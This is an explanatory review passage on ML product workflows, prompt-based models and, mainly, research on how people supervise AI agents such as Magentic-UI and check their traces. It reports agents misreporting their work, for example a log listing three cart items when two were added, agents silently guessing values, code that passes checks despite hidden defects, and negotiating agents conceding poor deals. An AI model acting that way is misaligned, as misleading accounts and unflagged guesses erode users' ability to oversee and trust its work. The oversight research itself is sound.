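Microsoft had long experience and plenty of specialists, so its workflow might not suit everyone. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, compared it with the work of 17 people at the bank ING. All nine stages matched what the bank did, but the researchers added three activities: a feasibility study to decide whether to go ahead, documentation reviewed by colleagues, and an assessment of the model's risks. The bank requires new documents and a manual audit before it releases a new version of a model. This makes quick iteration difficult, but the audit covers some of what the Microsoft paper leaves out.

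Smaller organizations have more basic problems. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organizations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. Data scientists and software engineers had trouble agreeing on what the product required, on the quality and amount of training data, and on how to combine their work.

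*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the widest comparison, combining 50 studies that covered more than 4,758 practitioners. Seventeen of the studies reported trouble with data quality, 11 with entanglement and related design complexity, and seven with tracking data versions. Nine reported that teams had no standard way to assess qualities such as fairness, security and safety. Seventeen found that people expected too much of machine learning, including customers who demanded no false positives. The 2019 paper is one of the 50, and the counts show how many studies mentioned a problem, not how many teams had it. Still, they make it unlikely that the main difficulties were unique to Microsoft.

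### Building on ready-made language models

Many teams no longer train a model. They rent a language model from a provider and control it with a prompt, the written instructions sent with each request. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 AI agents in detail and surveyed the builders of 86 that were in use or on trial. In 14 of the 20 cases, the team used a ready-made model without further training. In such cases the provider has already done most of the work in the middle of the nine-stage workflow, and the team mainly handles requirements, evaluation, deployment and monitoring.

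The data problem has partly moved from training to testing. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and 74% of the survey respondents who described their methods relied on people to check the output. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, found much the same at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 26 people and surveyed others, 182 of whom answered questions about language models. About 77% reported laborious manual testing, and one interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" A draft email reply can be acceptable in many ways, whereas a filter's choice of folder is right or wrong. About a third had brought in data scientists to help write tests, so teams still need data-science skills even when they don't train models. Fewer than 3% of the people invited to the survey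 replied, so the percentages are rough.

Entanglement is still a problem too, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the prompts fixed while successive versions of several models graded how well search results answered a query. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one set of queries fell from 56% to 36% with one prompt but rose from 39% to 45% with another. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misgraded 5.7% of the items the older version had graded correctly. Pan and colleagues found that new models could break agents' workflows and that some teams therefore kept old models running beside the new ones.

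They can't do so forever, because the provider decides when to retire a model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied public code changes on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of these late changes were clearly repairs, so not all of the applications had broken. Reuse has become much easier for teams that only write prompts, who typically added six lines of code to switch. Teams that had trained the old model further typically added nearly 700, so the 2019 finding still applies to them. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned a set of tests, so many teams may not have known what else had changed.

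Tests make switching models faster as well as safer. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio runs its test tasks on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail and repeats until everything passes. Tursio's first switch took a couple of months, and this method cut the time to a couple of weeks.

Users' corrections may now be harder to learn from than they were in 2019. Many of the Microsoft teams that Nahar and colleagues studied depended on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which few people click, and privacy rules kept developers from reading commercial customers' conversations. Developers also learn less from a thumbs-down on a draft reply, which shows only that something in it was wrong, than from a user dragging a message to another folder, which shows the right answer.

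## Supervising an AI agent and checking its work

An AI agent can send an email rather than just draft it, pay for a ticket or delete a file, and some of these actions can't be reversed. Agents also work for longer, sometimes for hours, so people often do something else while the agent works. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) identifies long tasks and real-world actions as the two main differences between agents and earlier AI models. Under Guideline 9, AI mistakes should be easy to correct, which is enough when a user can drag a misfiled message back. With an agent, the user may have to step in before the mistake happens.

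*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into 12 questions. Three are about what the user needs to tell the agent: the goal, the preferences to respect and what the agent should do differently next time. Five are about what the user needs to learn from the agent, such as what it is about to do, what it is doing now and whether it achieved the goal. The other four are about communication in both directions: how the agent can help people verify its work, how it can behave consistently, how much detail to give and which past interactions to take into account. Amershi is a co-author of both papers.

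The aim is common ground, where the person and the agent understand the task the same way. If someone asks an agent to book a shuttle to work and doesn't mention a stop, the agent may pick one, and the person won't notice a problem until they are waiting on the wrong corner. If the agent reported every click, the log would include the stop but would probably be too long for anyone to read.

### One errand in Magentic-UI

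Magentic-UI shows the agent's messages beside a live view of the web browser it controls. Mozannar and his co-authors give the example of an employee who needs a shuttle for the next day.

The employee types the request. Magentic-UI asks a question if the request is unclear, then lists its planned steps in plain English. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot, and the agent starts only after the employee accepts the plan. The researchers call this co-planning. Plain English makes a plan easy to edit, but the plan format can't express alternatives, such as taking the 8:30 shuttle if the 8:00 is full. The agent also often does more within a step than the plan describes, so someone who approves a plan hasn't approved every action.

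In co-tasking, the employee can take over the browser while the agent works, choose a different seat and hand control back. The agent can also ask the employee for help, for instance with the puzzles that websites use to block bots. The developers instructed it to try everything else first, because interruptions take up the user's time.

The agent needs approval before it pays. Developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a language model judges each click. That model can miss a risky click or interrupt the user unnecessarily. In a study with 12 users, six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though people did want to approve payments. Users who get too many requests could also start approving them without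 reading.

Afterward, the employee checks that the agent booked the right shuttle by looking through the trace, the record of plans, actions, explanations and screenshots that an agent shows its user. The employee can also save the plan for the next booking.

### How much a simulated user helped

Mozannar and colleagues tested this arrangement, known as having a human in the loop, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. A language model played the user. It commented on the agent's plan, helped when asked and supplied an answer if the agent didn't produce one.

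On its own, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks, or about 49. With help from a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9%, or about 84. Both the agent and this user ran on GPT-4o. A simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, but had no extra information raised the rate to 42.6%.

The agent asked the better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks, but that figure leaves out the comments on plans. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, about 29, so some of the 35 extra successes may have come from the user answering the question, not from the agent working better. The user also gave away the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself.

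The researchers call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. That assumes the person notices when to step in, and real users rarely have a worked solution to consult. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are useful for comparing conditions within the experiment but don't show what agents can do now.

### Errors that people miss

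In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar, Amershi and colleagues examined whether people notice an agent's errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

In one study, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. The tasks and several quotations match those in the 12-person study in the Magentic-UI paper. These appear to be the same sessions, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

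| Task | Failed attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
| Save all of a website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizers |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed a child's ticket price |

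These failures involved both the person and the agent. The agent guessed the price of a child's ticket for six people. Three of them noticed, but none of the three found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. The task was also vaguer than it looked, because ticket prices varied by day and Washington State residents paid less. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state.

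Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written summary with claims linked to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something the answer must satisfy, such as a train that runs on a Friday, and an assumption is a choice the agent made, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

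Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier sessions, then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments. The differences are small, and each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longest on the list, and the extra time alone might have helped them find errors.

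### Why a reasonable process misleads

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Suppose the agent plans to find the aquarium's day prices, multiply them by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. It can't find the price for the five-year-old, so it guesses $20 when the price is really $30 (both figures are invented for this example). The answer is wrong by $40, even though the plan and the arithmetic are right.

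Someone who checks the plan will find nothing wrong, and a flowchart may make the error harder to notice by showing the step "find ticket prices" without showing how well the agent carried it out. To catch the error, the user has to open the page that lists the prices, which is the work they wanted to avoid. In the last of the three studies, people often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

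Evidence can mislead in the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed support for every criterion they could think of. Similarly, in the survey on guideline 11, people trusted a product more just because it offered an explanation.

Seeing the agent's process helps people notice missing steps, so hiding it isn't the solution either. One participant rejected an answer after realizing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. Some people felt lost without the process. Participants consulted the original trace eight times when they had the list of requirements and assumptions, compared with four times when they had the flowchart.

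### A clearer display and more confidence in wrong answers

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Their new display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. They had about five minutes per answer, and half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5.

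| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time per answer overall | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

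The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary, with a correction for small samples. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain.

The paper's summary says that people found errors faster with the new display, but the interval for that result includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the display saved time. The rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly better supported, because its interval barely excludes zero and, judging by the paper's averages, rests on 22 judgments.

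More discouragingly, people identified only 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the new display, the same number as with the ordinary trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because people made two more correct judgments out of 48, both accepting right answers that had been rejected with the ordinary trace.

The new display's check marks may have added to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. The check marks would be more reliable if a separate source had to confirm them. The researchers suggest using automated judges to track requirements, but people would then need to know how often the judges are wrong.

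The study has other limits. Participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. All of them worked in technology, and they checked only finished answers that the researchers had classed as right or wrong.

### The case for keeping people involved

Mozannar and colleagues argue that people will remain essential even as agents improve, because people need to keep control of their own affairs, settle ambiguities and guide agents as circumstances change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that the right answer often depends on the user. One participant was satisfied with five of the six tuna recipes, and others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options. A better model can't remove that uncertainty, because some of the user's preferences haven't formed yet.

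These are good reasons to ask people what they want, but weaker reasons to rely on them to catch an agent's mistakes. Seven of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI sessions edited plans to add their own preferences, which supports asking them. But in the last study, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, although checking was their only job. The researchers warn that describing and summarizing an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". A company could blame the person who approved a result even if the display had made the error hard to see.

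Research from outside Microsoft has found similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes wrote code that visibly failed and sometimes wrote code that passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they either ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defect or misread evidence of it. The researchers also interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom had become more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

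Professional programmers take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, an assumption that fails when a defect is hidden. Nobody could read everything a fast agent writes, and the researchers describe the developers' approach as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

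The interviews also show that developers supervised agents in ways that a test of finished answers doesn't measure. They set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and watched it run, as well as reviewing the results. Forbidding an agent to touch a live database, for example, can prevent a deletion that the developer would otherwise have to notice afterwards.

Since people respond to visible failures, an agent should make its own failures visible. For the aquarium, it could put "child's price not found, estimated at $20" beside the total instead of deep in the trace. Participants in the oversight studies asked for this kind of information. But the agent can only report problems it can detect, so other defects will stay hidden. An unusually slow run may also deserve a closer look. On a different set of web tasks, Mozannar and colleagues found that the median successful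 run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237.

### Agents that deal with other agents

Amershi's team now also studies agents that negotiate with each other, which can complete a task but get the user a poor result. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), which she co-wrote, tests agents that schedule a meeting or buy a product for a user while another agent represents the other side. It scores the share of the available value that the agent wins. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $60 scores 1 and $100 scores 0. A separate score measures whether the agent negotiated competently, since a good price might be luck. The four models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly all the tasks, but their purchases scored at or near zero. Telling them to push for the user's interests helped only somewhat. The meeting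 results are harder to interpret, because Microsoft Research reports average scores below the midpoint but also says that Gemini 3 Flash reached at least the midpoint in 90% of tasks. The two sides' preferences were always exact opposites, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can find a deal that suits both. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an earlier simulated market from the same research program, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes such weakness to habits that suit an assistant, such as openness and eagerness to agree, and describes training small models to bargain harder.
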